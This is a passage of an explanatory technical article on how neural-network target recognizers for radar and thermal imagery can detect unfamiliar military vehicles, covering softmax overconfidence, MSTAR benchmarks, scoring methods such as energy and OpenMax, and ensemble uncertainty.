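# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection for unfamiliar military targets

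## Why a target recognizer names things it has never seen

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and name objects of military interest in sensor data. The data may come from a camera, a thermal imager, an imaging radar, or a receiver that picks up pulses from someone else's radar. Engineers have worked on ATR for decades, and over roughly the last ten years most have turned to deep neural networks, which learn from labeled examples to tell targets apart.

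A target recognizer usually has two parts, which *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) describes as detection and classification. Detection picks out regions of a scene that may hold a target, and classification gives each region a name from a fixed list of known classes. An object or emitter of any type not on the list is an unknown target. A closed-set recognizer can output only names on its list, so it gives an unknown target one of those. A human observer can instead answer "unknown", which is a category in military identification procedure. The wrong name can also come with a high confidence score, as with the experimental targeting algorithm that a US Air Force general called "confidently wrong" in 2021.

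Open-set recognition is the attempt to fix this: the recognizer should still name known classes correctly, and should answer "unknown" for everything else.

### From an image chip to a name

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. A detector cuts a small square, perhaps 128 pixels on a side and called a chip, from the image around a possible vehicle. A neural network passes the chip's pixel values through layers that each multiply their inputs by learned weights, add them up and apply a simple nonlinear function. Just before the decision, the network has reduced the chip to a vector of several hundred numbers, called its features. Training settles on whatever features separate the known classes, so nobody chooses what they mean.

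For a radar emitter, the input is a digitized pulse or a few measurements, such as the pulse's carrier frequency, its width and the interval to the next pulse. The later steps are the same. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), for instance, uses a list of known classes and one extra output for everything else to identify drones by their radio signals.

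From the features, the last layer computes one number per known class, the logit. It is a weighted sum, with its own weights for each class. A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a recognizer knows three vehicles and a chip produces these logits:

| Known class | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
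|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 (tank) | 6 | 403.4 | 99.1% |
| BMP-2 (infantry fighting vehicle) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| ZIL-131 (truck) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

The division forces the three probabilities to sum to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". The 99.1% therefore means only that the evidence favors T-72 over the other two names. An unseen tank with a similar hull and turret could produce the same three logits and get the same 99.1%. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and uses only the gaps between them. If an odd vehicle matches all three classes poorly and gives logits of 1, −4 and −5, the gaps are unchanged and the answer is again T-72 at 99.1%.

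Adding a fourth output for "other" does not help by itself. Training raises the probability of each example's correct label, so without examples of "other" the network learns to keep that output low.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. The network classified the noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%, and pictures of typeface characters with an average of 92%. They attributed much of this confidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in the probabilities.

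In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that when almost any input to the usual kind of network is scaled up, the top probability eventually approaches 100%. These networks are built from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits change linearly at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. The proof requires inputs that can grow forever, and Hein and colleagues concede that it does not cover images, whose pixel values have a ceiling. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks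 makes confidence fall with distance from the training data, but not that a particular unseen tank will score high.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

People who talk about "unknown" targets often run together four situations that call for different answers.

| Input | Example | Shift | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new type | A tank that is not on the list | Semantic | "Unknown" |
| A modified known type | A T-72 with added armor or a roof cage | Covariate, if the list has one entry for all T-72s | "T-72" |
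| A known type under new conditions | A T-72 in snow, or from a steeper angle | Covariate | "T-72" |
| No target at all | A shed or a patch of rough ground | Semantic | Rejection |

Semantic shift means that the object belongs to a new class. Covariate shift means that the appearance or conditions have changed but the correct label has not. With X for the input and Y for the label, covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the label that goes with a given input. Definitions of semantic shift differ slightly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs change too. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a change in P(Y), the mix of labels, and notes that this also changes P(X). For target recognition, that change in P(X) matters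 more than the choice of definition, because a new tank also *looks* new. A score that reacts to unfamiliar appearance will tend to react to both a new tank and a familiar tank in snow, but the user wants the first marked as unknown and the second named.

Whether a modified vehicle counts as a new class depends on the recognizer's list of classes. If the user needs to tell an early T-72 from a late one, the list should have an entry for each, and a third variant is then a new class. Sensor data cannot determine this, because it depends on what the user wants to know.

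New viewing conditions can mislead a recognizer as much as new types can. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) released a large set of SAR images of 40 civilian vehicle types in *ATRNet-STAR*. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used it to simulate a reference library with gaps. Thirty types had training images at depression angles (how far below the horizontal the radar looks) of 15° and 60°, and ten types had them only at 15°. In the test at 60°, the network misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the other thirty, where blind guessing would have given 75%. It named only 9.0% correctly, so its errors on these known types resembled a closed-set recognizer's errors on unknown ones. When all forty types lacked training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%, so filling most of the gaps made recognition worse for the types left out. Shaya suspects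 that the network learned to associate the look of the steeper angle with the thirty types it had seen there. The study is a single-author preprint that tested only one split of the types, though the drop in accuracy appeared in every repetition.

The shed is also a semantic shift, because its label is not on the list, but an analyst would want the shed discarded and the new tank reported. A test that fills its "unknown" set with empty ground therefore measures an easier and less useful ability than spotting an unseen vehicle.

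### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not their class is new. Open-set recognition flags only inputs from new classes, and it must also classify inputs from known ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) treats the question of whether an image is semantically different from the training classes as separate from whether the model is uncertain or the low-level appearance has changed. If the training data includes T-72s but no snow, a strict OOD detector should flag an image of a T-72 in snow, while an open-set recognizer should label it "T-72".

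Researchers do not consistently follow this division. Yang and colleagues hold that most OOD detection work also looks for new classes, and that the two fields differ mainly in how they build tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets as the unknowns. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead match open-set recognition to semantic shift and OOD detection to covariate shift. They also ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that a method that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The methods are therefore largely interchangeable, but the two problems still differ in what the user counts as a mistake.

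Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so a detector that flags it as unfamiliar has made an error. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to decline anything unlike its training data. One could easily argue for the same exception in targeting, but the detector would then flag familiar vehicles whenever the season or terrain changed.

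Unknowns also differ in difficulty. A near unknown closely resembles a known class, as a T-62 tank resembles a T-72. A far unknown does not, such as a ship shown to a recognizer trained on armored vehicles. *OpenOOD* (2022) built its near sets to differ from the known data only in class, and its far sets to differ in style as well. For ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near sets from far ones by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. A high score on far unknowns is weak evidence that a recognizer can detect an unfamiliar tank among familiar ones.

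### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Almost every method in the field computes an unknown score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) is at or above λ, the output is "unknown"; otherwise the recognizer gives its usual name. The simplest score is one minus the top probability, which is about 0.009 for the T-72 example. The engineer can set λ without any examples of unknown targets, using images of known targets that were kept out of training. The engineer chooses λ so that 95% of these images score below it, and the other 5% become false alarms.

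AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown gets a higher unknown score than a random known, so it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the noise images averaged 91% confidence, yet the AUROC was 0.90 because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. Confidence can therefore be badly misleading about one image but still useful for ranking many.

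FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the share of unknowns that the recognizer accepts as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of knowns, and lower is better. The name stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and it can refer to different quantities depending on which inputs a paper counts as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts the knowns, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count the unknowns, so their FPR95 is the share of knowns wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknowns.

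Suppose a system with an FPR95 of 60% makes 1,000 detections in a day, 20 of which are novel targets.

| | Flagged "unknown" | Given a known name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known targets | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Novel targets | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

The analyst gets 57 flags, of which 8, about one in seven, are novel targets. The other 12 novel targets are recorded under the names of known vehicles. If 200 of the 1,000 detections had been novel, the same detector would have flagged 40 knowns and 80 novel targets, so two flags in three would have been right. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases because they measure knowns and unknowns as separate groups and don't account for how common each group is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this weakness of AUROC when one group is much rarer than the other. Some of the 931 accepted knowns may also have the wrong known name,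 which the table doesn't show.

### MSTAR, the usual test set

Most of the SAR research on this problem uses one public collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Sandia National Laboratories gathered the images in September 1995 and November 1996 with support from DARPA, the US defense research agency, and the Air Force, according to *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023). The standard task has ten vehicles: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armored vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). The images have a resolution of about 0.3 meters and show each vehicle from nearly every compass direction.

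In the standard MSTAR split, networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on 3,203 images taken at 15°. This version includes three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72. A smaller version, used in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022), has 2,747 training and 2,426 test images. Harder "extended operating conditions" use depression angles of 30° or 45°, or different variants of a vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) counted more than 17 forms of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, so "MSTAR accuracy" figures in two papers may be based on different tests.

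Networks now score near 99% on the standard split of MSTAR, a dataset that over half of SAR recognition studies still rely on, according to Liu and colleagues. That accuracy may not all come from recognizing the vehicles. Shaya blanked out the middle of every chip, including the vehicle, trained on the thin frame of ground that remained, and still got 73.3% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

For an open-set test, researchers typically leave a few of the ten vehicles out of training and use them as unknowns in testing. Those unknowns are imaged by the same radar and mostly on the same grassland as the knowns, which keeps covariate shift small. But if the ground around a vehicle helps reveal its class, it may also help reveal that a vehicle is new, and that clue would not be available on a battlefield. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) notes that the release also includes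 separate images of empty ground and of confusers, which are vehicles that testers include because they resemble a target but are not on the target list.

### Seven views on what to do

Researchers and military users disagree about the remedy. Some think an ordinary classifier's logits and features already contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar target, and that the task is to find the right way to extract it. Others want a model that gives separate uncertainty estimates for ambiguous images and for kinds of images it has too little data on. A third group would train the recognizer on substitutes for unknown targets, either real images of other things or artificial images. An objection to all three approaches is that a classifier trained only on known targets keeps only the information that separates them, and may discard whatever would distinguish a new one.

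Others would change the task. Open-vocabulary models match images to any text label a user supplies, so fewer objects go unnamed. Advocates of rapid learning accept that unfamiliar targets will appear and focus on adding them to the recognizer within hours or days. Still others think people following set procedures should handle unknown targets, using software as one source of evidence among several.

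Much of the dispute is about facts. A recognizer can only label an object unknown if the detector has found it first, and a detector trained on familiar vehicles may miss an unfamiliar one. Scores that work on a clean test set may fail when the weather changes or when the unknown looks like a T-72. Most of the evidence comes from images, and the results may differ for radar and radio emitters. It is also unclear what a test can show about unknowns in general, because someone chose which unknowns to include.

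## The view that a classifier's own scores can reveal an unknown target

A closed-set recognizer computes logits and features for every chip, including chips of vehicles outside its known classes. Supporters of score-based rejection hold that these values already differ for unknown targets, and that a short formula and a threshold can detect the difference.

Much of the appeal is practical. Engineers don't need images of unknown targets, which matters when an opponent has kept a vehicle hidden. Scoring adds little computation, because the network does nearly all the computation in producing its logits. Engineers can also add a score to a recognizer already in service without retraining it, so its labels for accepted targets stay the same. If the recognizer outputs only labels and probabilities, they can put a threshold on the top probability. If they also have access to the logits, the features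 and the original training images, they can measure how far a new chip lies from each known class.

### From Chow's rule to open-space risk

The idea of a recognizer that sometimes declines to answer predates modern neural networks. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when to decline in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong name, 0 for a right name, and *d* for declining. If the top probability is *p*, giving the name carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the recognizer should decline whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. If a wrong name is ten times as bad as passing the chip to an analyst, *d* is 0.1 and the recognizer should answer only when its top probability is at least 90%. No other rule has a lower average penalty, provided the probabilities are correct.

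For unknown targets they are not correct, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. The probability that Chow's rule needs is a product:

P(T-72 | x) = P(x is a known class | x) × P(T-72 | x, and x is a known class)

Softmax estimates only the second factor. In the running example that factor is 99.1%, but if half of all chips that look like this one come from unlisted vehicles, the true probability of a T-72 is about 49.6%, and Chow's rule would decline to classify the chip. With softmax alone, the rule can handle a chip that could be either a T-72 or a T-62 when both are on the list, but it needs some estimate of the first factor to handle new types.

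Walter Scheirer and colleagues approached the missing factor through geometry in 2013, in the paper that gave open-set recognition its formal definition. They called the region far from any training example "open space", and argued that a recognizer takes a risk whenever it gives a known name to a point there. Let f(x) be 1 where the recognizer accepts x as a given class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space and S a large ball that contains O together with the class's training examples. Open-space risk is then a ratio of volumes:

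R(f) = (integral of f over O) ÷ (integral of f over S)

A good recognizer minimizes open-space risk plus a constant times its error on the training data. Both terms are needed, because a recognizer could eliminate open-space risk by rejecting every input, which would make it useless. Training error isn't enough either, since an ordinary classifier can have none and still accept every input.

An ordinary linear classifier does badly on the first term. It puts a plane between two classes and accepts everything on one side, however far away, so nearly all the volume it accepts is open space. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel plane behind the class, which reduced the accepted region to a slab. Later versions also made the probability of membership fall with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues' proof about scaled-up inputs implies that a threshold on softmax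 doesn't achieve this.

### Four scores

In the formulas below, zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its softmax probability and h is the feature vector. The four standard scores are signed so that a higher number always means a less familiar input.

| Name | Unknown score S(x) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ |
| Maximum logit | −max zₖ |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) |
| Mahalanobis distance | the smallest value, over all classes k, of (h − mₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − mₖ) |

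Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline used the first score. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020, with an optional "temperature" setting, which is set to 1 in the table. Energy sums the exponentials of the logits for all the known classes before taking a logarithm, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

The difference appears if all three logits in the T-72 example drop by 4, from 6, 1 and 0 to 2, −3 and −4. A third chip with three equal logits is worth adding.

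| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 99.1% | 6 | −6.01 |
| 2, −3, −4 | 99.1% | 2 | −2.01 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 33.3% | 2 | −3.10 |

Softmax does not separate the first two chips and scores the third as by far the least familiar. The maximum logit separates the first chip from the others but gives the second and third the same score. Energy ranks the second chip as the least familiar, ahead of the third with its three equal logits, because three moderate matches add up to more evidence than one. Energy equals the logarithm of the top probability minus the maximum logit, so the two level-sensitive scores are almost identical when one class is far ahead and differ most when several classes tie. Which score works best depends on whether unknown vehicles tend to resemble several known classes at once or none of them, and this cannot be determined from the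 formulas.

Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, works on the features instead. An engineer runs the training images through the network once and records the average feature vector mₖ of each class and a covariance matrix C, which describes how features vary together within a class. The distance measures deviations from the class average relative to that variation. Suppose one feature typically varies by 5 units among T-72 chips and another, independent of it, by 1. Two new chips that are each 5 units from the average, one in the first feature and the other in the second, are equally far from it by ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 25.

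A threshold on this distance accepts a closed ellipsoid around each class average, so it limits the accepted region as Scheirer and colleagues wanted. But the limit applies to features, and a network can give very different images similar features.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, published by Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult in 2016, combines distances and logits to give the recognizer an output for "unknown" without any unknown examples. Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022) applied it to radar chips of military vehicles in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* and published the intermediate numbers, so readers can follow the calculation.

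The preparation happens once, after ordinary training:

1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of its training images. The result is the class's mean activation vector. With eight known classes it has eight entries.
2. Measure the distance from each training image's logit vector to the mean of its own class.
3. Take only the largest of these distances, perhaps the top twenty, and fit a Weibull distribution to them. This is a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, such as the highest flood in a century. It gives a number w(d) between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when a distance d is extreme even by the standards of the class's oddest training images.

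For a new chip, the recognizer then does the following:

4. Measure the distance from the chip's logit vector to every class mean, and read off wₖ for each class.
5. Rank the classes by logit and give them rank weights rₖ. With eight classes, the top one gets 1, the next 0.875, and so on down to 0.125.
6. Replace each logit zₖ with zₖ(1 − rₖwₖ). A class that scored high but whose mean is far away loses most of its logit.
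7. Add up everything taken away, and make that sum the logit of a new class called "unknown".
8. Apply softmax to the nine numbers.

In one of Giusti and colleagues' examples, the BTR-70 had the highest logit, 22.38. The chip's logit vector was only 5.53 from the BTR-70 mean, so w was 0 and the BTR-70 logit stayed the same. The amounts subtracted from the other classes' logits gave "unknown" a logit of 14.24, well below 22.38, so the answer remained BTR-70.

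A second chip had its highest logit, 20.95, for the M2, an American infantry fighting vehicle. Softmax over its eight logits gives the M2 a probability of 99.2%, and the maximum logit wouldn't have flagged the chip either, since the average M2 training image scored only 16.99. But the chip also had a logit of 16.17 for the BTR-70, where M2 images average 3.53. The mismatch showed only in the full vector of eight logits, which lay about 20 from both the M2 and BTR-70 class means, far enough for w to reach 0.99 in each case. OpenMax removed nearly all of the M2's logit, gave "unknown" a logit of 39.94, and rejected the chip.

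Two settings must be chosen by hand: the number of large distances in the Weibull fit and the number of top-ranked classes whose logits change. Together they act as a threshold. *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* identifies two resulting errors, rejecting a known target and accepting an unknown one. Giusti and colleagues trace both to step 7, which sums shares of the logits to score "unknown". A negative logit lowers this sum, so a network with many negative logits may give "unknown" too low a score to be chosen. Excluding the lowest-ranked classes avoids this, but they note that choosing how many to exclude presumes some knowledge of the unknowns. In a network that produces no negative logits, the sum can become so large that known targets are rejected.

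The proportional-similarity variant drops the Weibull fit and uses all the distance information. It first subtracts the lowest logit from all the others, which removes the negative values. It then adjusts each logit according to how similar the chip is to each class, relative to how similar the classes are to one another. A chip that resembles both the M1 and the M60 is less likely to be an unknown target if those two tanks normally resemble each other.

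### Does a better classifier detect unknowns better?

Sagar Vaze and colleagues argued for this view in *Open-Set Recognition*, claiming that training an ordinary classifier well could achieve most of the progress credited to special open-set methods. Across the field's standard image tests, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. The correlation could have been negative, since a network that fits its known classes very closely might lose information that would help it detect a new one.

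Some of that correlation probably comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits, so they score highest on both measures whatever the method. Results within a single dataset are stronger evidence. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, Vaze and colleagues kept the network design fixed and improved only the training. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC with the maximum logit rose from 0.696 to 0.830. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 0.577 for the softmax baseline, a figure Vaze and colleagues traced to a study that trained its models for only 30 passes through the data.

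Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully certain, added 4.6 points of AUROC on TinyImageNet but only 1.7 points of accuracy, so the training recipe must also improve AUROC in some way other than by raising accuracy.

Averaged over six standard tests, the well-trained baseline with the maximum logit scored 0.7 points higher than the best published results. With the same training improvements, the leading specialized method differed from the baseline by 0.03 points. That method generates artificial unknowns during training, so they added almost no benefit on these tests.

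Their explanation starts from the logit, the product of a class's weight vector and the image's feature vector. A longer feature vector widens the gaps between logits, which lowers the training loss when the image is correctly classified. If an image is hard to classify, longer features would increase the loss from a possible mistake, so training keeps them short. In an experiment with six known classes of everyday photographs, the average feature length grew much more for known classes than for unknown ones during training. The maximum logit reflects this length, but softmax removes much of the information about it. The argument relies on a new object affecting the network in the same way as a hard example of a known class, and critics object that such a score measures difficulty instead of novelty.

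Vaze and colleagues also found cases where the correlation was weaker. Across different network designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant, although within one family of networks it was at least 0.99 for both. On the standard tests, the trend became less clear at very high accuracy. They suggest that accuracy may have too little room left to rise for a trend to show, or that the relationship itself may weaken. Either way, a team whose recognizer is already almost perfect on MSTAR's known vehicles can't do much more to improve its score on unknown ones by raising accuracy.

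Their most relevant results for target recognition come from sets of closely related types. With 50 known aircraft types, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.907 on unknown aircraft that shared few visible attributes with the known ones, and 0.823 on those that shared more. With 100 known bird species, the figures were 0.883 and 0.793.

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined models that match images to text labels. As in earlier work, more accurate classifiers were also better at separating known from unknown, but detectors, which must first find objects in a scene, showed no clear relationship between the two abilities. An ATR system contains a detector as well as a classifier, so improving its accuracy on known targets may not make the whole system better at separating them from unknown ones.

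Classifiers that are less accurate on known classes also seem to be worse at detecting unknown ones. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a model that sorted brain recordings into known seizure types with 55% to 74% accuracy detected unknown inputs with an AUROC of only 0.551 using softmax scores and 0.642 using energy scores. The paper attributes part of the poor separation of known from unknown inputs to the classifier's moderate accuracy.

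### Tests on military vehicles

Radar researchers have combined classifiers with rejection rules since at least 2019, when Zelnio and Pavy's *Open set SAR target classification* joined a neural network to a support vector machine, the type of classifier that Scheirer and colleagues had modified. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* adapted OpenMax to SAR with the stated aim of needing no prior knowledge of the unknowns. Gao, Huang and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* treats OOD detection and open-set recognition as two settings of one problem, rejecting outliers.

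Giusti and colleagues trained their classifier on 630 images of eight known vehicles, including the T-72, M1 and M60. They tested it on 538 images, 104 of which showed two unknown vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2. They argue that their variant reduces both of OpenMax's errors. In the peer review published with their paper, *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, one referee wrote that the submitted manuscript did not explain how the method separates known from unknown classes, and asked for the reason behind any threshold. Another asked what "no threshold" meant. In OpenMax itself, the simplest rule is to answer "unknown" when the output for "unknown" is the largest of the nine. This avoids an explicit threshold, but the result still depends on the hand-chosen settings.

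A much simpler score did reasonably well on MSTAR. In *An Open-Set Recognition Approach for SAR Targets Using Only Classification Scores*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. They reasoned that this gap is usually wider for a known vehicle than for an unknown one. Like softmax, the gap does not depend on the overall level of the logits. They fitted a normal curve to the gaps of known training images and set the threshold so that, according to the curve, 99.95% of known targets would pass. The comparison below uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a recognizer's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds.

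| Known and unknown classes | Never answers "unknown" | MLOSR, a more complex method | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.963 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.893 | 0.868 | 0.921 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.886 |

The first column gives the scores of the same network without its rejection step. Although this version never rejects anything, it still gets 0.947 with one unknown class, so an F1 score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a system detects unknown targets. Rejection adds 1.6 points with one unknown class and 5.7 with three.

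A threshold fitted to training gaps is likely to reject more known targets than planned, because a network usually has larger gaps on images it trained on than on new images of the same vehicles. Fitting the normal curve needs no unknown examples, but Sun and colleagues compared several pass rates by their F1 on a test that included the unknown vehicles, a comparison an engineer in the field couldn't make. With three unknown classes, F1 ranged from 0.857 to 0.886 across those pass rates, and even the lowest score was better than that of never rejecting.

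The DSIAC study is the best comparison on non-radar military imagery. Safaei and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory, used visible and thermal images of six types of military vehicle (including the T-72 and BMP-2), a pickup and a sport vehicle, taken at distances of 1,000 to 3,000 meters. They cropped out each vehicle using the bounding boxes supplied with the data, so the results don't include missed detections. In each trial they chose five of the eight types at random as known and treated the other three as unknown.

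Their own method adds one yes-or-no classifier per known type. The T-72's classifier is trained to accept T-72s and reject the other four types. Training each classifier on every image would bias it toward no, because it would have far more negative examples than positive ones. Each image therefore adjusts only the classifier for its own type and the one for the wrong type that currently scores highest. At test time, the ordinary network predicts the most likely type, and the matching yes-or-no classifier confirms or rejects it. The method needs no examples of unknown targets, but the new classifiers are trained together with the rest of the network, so adding them to a recognizer already in service requires retraining it.

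The results for all distances combined were these. The accuracy figures treat "unknown" as a sixth class alongside the five known types.

| Method | AUROC, visible | AUROC, thermal | Accuracy, visible | Accuracy, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.947 | 0.920 | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Maximum logit | 0.917 | 0.888 | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 0.939 | 0.908 | 81.6% | 81.4% |
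| Yes-or-no classifiers | 0.949 | 0.929 | 86.3% | 86.4% |

The new method beats plain softmax by 0.2 points of AUROC on visible images and 0.9 on thermal ones, both less than the variation between trials. Its accuracy is higher by 5.2 and 8.3 points, respectively. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold, so part of the larger lead may come from how the thresholds were set. Safaei and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.9 without deriving it from a target false-alarm rate, and did not report how they set the thresholds of the competing methods.

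Every score performed worse at longer range. As the distance grew from 1,000 to 3,000 meters, the AUROC of softmax fell from 0.961 to 0.897 on visible images and from 0.943 to 0.861 on thermal ones. The AUROC of the yes-or-no classifiers fell by similar amounts, to 0.920 on visible images and 0.875 on thermal ones. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to the target appearing smaller, which leaves the network too little detail to learn good features even for the known types.

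The maximum logit did worse than softmax here, the reverse of what Vaze and colleagues found. Shorter training may explain the difference. Safaei and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, against 600 in most of Vaze and colleagues' experiments, and the difference in feature length that favors the logit develops during training. Both teams also tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with six classes treated as known and four as unknown. Safaei and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.697 for the maximum logit and 0.736 for their own method, while Vaze and colleagues reported 0.936 for the maximum logit. The networks differed and the class splits may have too, but the 20-point gap between Vaze and colleagues' maximum logit and Safaei and colleagues' own method suggests that training matters more than the choice of score. The DSIAC comparison may therefore understate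 how well an ordinary recognizer could do with longer training.

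## The view that the model should represent its own ignorance

A recognizer can give the same unknown score to a blurred image of a T-72 and a sharp image of a tank outside its known classes. A closer look may identify the T-72, but it won't identify the other tank, because the recognizer has no class for it. Supporters of Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and evidential deep learning therefore want the recognizer to report uncertainty caused by a poor image separately from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar target.

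Aleatoric uncertainty arises when an image fits more than one class, and more training images would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) argues that models used in safety-critical settings should measure epistemic uncertainty explicitly and avoid confident decisions when it is high.

### Splitting the uncertainty

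Suppose an engineer has trained several networks, called members, to do the same task. For one chip, member m outputs a set of probabilities pₘ, and p̄ is the average of these sets. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

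H(p̄) = (average of H(pₘ) over the members) + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part and measures how uncertain the members' individual predictions are. The mutual information is the remainder, and it grows as those predictions diverge. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) lists mutual information as one of two standard measures of epistemic uncertainty.

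Three cases with two known classes, the T-72 and the BMP-2, show how the split works.

| Members' outputs | Averaged output | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half are sure of T-72, half of BMP-2 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All are sure of T-72 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged output is 50/50 both when every member is undecided and when confident members are evenly split. No score calculated from the average can separate those cases, but mutual information can. One disagreeing member can be enough to raise it. If four of five members give the T-72 99% and the fifth gives the BMP-2 99%, mutual information is 0.65 bits, while average entropy is only 0.08 bits.

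Unanimous error is the failure that matters for an unfamiliar tank, and it can happen because all the ensemble members learned from the same images. If a turret and a long gun were enough to separate the T-72 from everything else on the list, every member may rely on those features and call the new tank a T-72 with certainty, which makes both uncertainties zero. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, so it is always low when the averaged output is confident.

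An ensemble helps only if its members disagree about unfamiliar vehicles. Shen and colleagues call it an implicit assumption that, as training data grow, the models will agree on familiar inputs and keep disagreeing on others. Critics of classifiers trained only on known targets doubt that the disagreement lasts.

### Where the members come from

The theory behind this comes from Bayesian statistics. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the training data D. The prediction for a chip x averages over all weight settings w:

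P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw

A network can have millions of weights, so nobody can compute this integral exactly. Practical methods instead average over a small number of weight settings, and each method chooses those settings differently.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition* (2023) calls this arguably the most straightforward way to estimate predictive uncertainty, but notes that training takes a long time and that the computer must store every member.

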